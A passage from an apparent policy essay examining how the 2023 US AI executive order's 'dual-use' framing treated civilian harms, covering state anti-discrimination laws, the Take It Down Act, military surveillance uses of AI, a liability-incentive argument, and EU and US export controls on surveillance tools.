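State legislatures addressed some of these harms through other laws. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care, but postponed it the next year. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, which preserves the disparate-impact standard in that state. Other states have passed laws on companion chatbots and AI therapy.

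The federal government tried to stop some of this. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The order says that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" (Federal Register, 2025). It presents state regulation as a disadvantage in a race with foreign adversaries, so security arguments did play a part here, though they were about competition. Trump's recommendations for overriding state law exempted laws that protect children.

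Congress meanwhile passed the Take It Down Act, which the House approved 409 to 2 and Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty the FTC enforces. The Act is the hardest fact to reconcile with the displacement claim because it addresses a harm to ordinary people, while Congress had apparently still passed no law on the safety of frontier models after three years of warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

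The Act also shows which harms get this treatment. Fake intimate images have sympathetic victims and obvious wrongdoers, and banning them places little burden on AI developers. The victims of biased hiring are harder to see, and the two parties disagree about whether an unintended effect counts as discrimination.

### Harms from military use

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the focus on CBRN weapons has also hidden the use of AI within national security for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). In their view, these are the uses "most grounded in actual deployments of AI", while a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon remains hypothetical.

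They start from the fact that companies train commercial models on text and images that include a great deal of personal information. The same kinds of information help an army decide whom to watch and whom to attack, so a commercial model can connect advertising data to a target list. They point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel has used in Gaza, as a warning of what happens when an army relies on error-prone predictions about people. They acknowledge that none of these systems is a foundation model, but they describe US contractors and officials proposing similar roles for foundation models.

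They then argue that the 2023 order's compute threshold missed all this. It "effectively" exempted current military uses from reporting, because almost every existing model was trained with less compute than the threshold and armies often want a smaller model tuned for one task. Keeping weights secret would not help much either, because an adversary can recover training data or copy a model's behaviour by querying it. They want personal data removed from the training of commercial models, and they think military systems may need to be kept entirely separate from those models.

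The criticism of the order's wording is fair, because the order applied a term with a military history to commercial models without addressing what the American military would do with them. The argument about personal data is weaker. A system that picks targets mostly needs current information about where particular people are and whom they talk to, which an army gets from phones and cameras. A language model adds the ability to sort through that information quickly, and it would have that ability even if its developer had removed every name from the training data. Khlaaf and her co-authors recognize that they are asking for a lot, since they call the problem of personal data "likely existential" for controls on commercial models.

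It is also doubtful that the CBRN focus caused the order to omit military AI. The order left that subject to a separate national security memorandum, which the White House finished in October 2024 along with a framework that prohibited some uses and required safeguards for others. The European Union's AI Act doesn't regulate models as "dual-use" and addresses civil rights in detail, yet it also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments seem to leave their own militaries out of technology rules whether or not they use the term "dual-use".

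*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) extends the argument, saying that governments developed strict methods for judging acceptable risk during the nuclear arms race and that people now cite an AI race with China as a reason to abandon them. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic supports part of this concern. Whether the armed forces could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons depended on the terms of a contract, and no rule about dual-use models covered the question.

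### Why mass-casualty risks might need special powers

Defenders of the order's priorities can reply that consumer harms and mass-casualty harms call for different law. Courts deal with most consumer harms afterwards, by making the company pay. That works if the victims are alive, the company can afford the damages, and the prospect of paying makes it careful beforehand. None of this holds for a catastrophe. Suppose that a company worth $20 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $2 trillion disaster:

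expected harm = 0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion a year

the most it can expect to pay = 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million a year

Even if courts always found the company liable, it would have only 1 percent of the right incentive. In practice, the company would also argue that the terrorist who used its model was to blame. To prevent the disaster, a government needs information before the model is released, and the reporting duty was meant to provide it.

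The numbers are invented, and trials of marginal risk have not settled the real probability. But the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it does not require anyone to neglect consumers. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked senators for both compulsory testing of models that could pose CBRN threats and stronger liability when AI systems do harm.

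Some ordinary harms are also hard to remedy after the fact. For example, damages do not restore the health of a patient whom an insurer's software wrongly refused treatment. Advance reporting is also justified partly because it reveals hidden information, which a rejected job applicant lacks just as a biosecurity official does. The reply therefore justifies special powers over the most dangerous models, but it does not justify leaving the makers of hiring software without any duty to report.

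### Surveillance tools and human rights

Export control law is one test of whether the term itself excludes civilian harms. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found that European companies had sold surveillance equipment to governments that used it against dissidents. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added some of these products to their dual-use list in 2012 and 2013. In 2016 the European Commission proposed going much further by making human rights a central purpose of dual-use controls, but several member states and exporters resisted.

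The compromise, Regulation 2021/821, took effect in September 2021. It covers "cyber-surveillance items", meaning dual-use products specially designed for watching people covertly through information and telecommunications systems. A company needs a licence to export such an item, even one that is not on the control list, if the authorities tell it that the buyer may use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. A company that discovers such a risk through its own checks must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. The regulation still defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes, but the cyber-surveillance rule is meant to keep police forces from harming people's privacy and liberty.

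The United States had done similar things without changing the definition. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies on its Entity List for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Two years later it added NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus. The Commerce Department, which would have collected the AI companies' reports, had therefore already applied dual-use controls to discriminatory facial recognition, but only when it was used on people in China.

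Export controls cover sales to foreign buyers, so they could never have protected American shoppers or tenants. For that kind of protection, the European Union relies on its privacy law and the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems rather than export controls.

But section 3(k) was not an export control, so the White House could define the term as it chose. The section's harm clause already covered the economy, and the words "such as" introduced its three examples, so the list was open-ended. A model that let criminals defraud people on a national scale could have met the definition as written, and NIST's draft guidance did extend to fake intimate images. The term could have covered many civilian harms, but the White House did not try to extend it to them in the compulsory part of the order.
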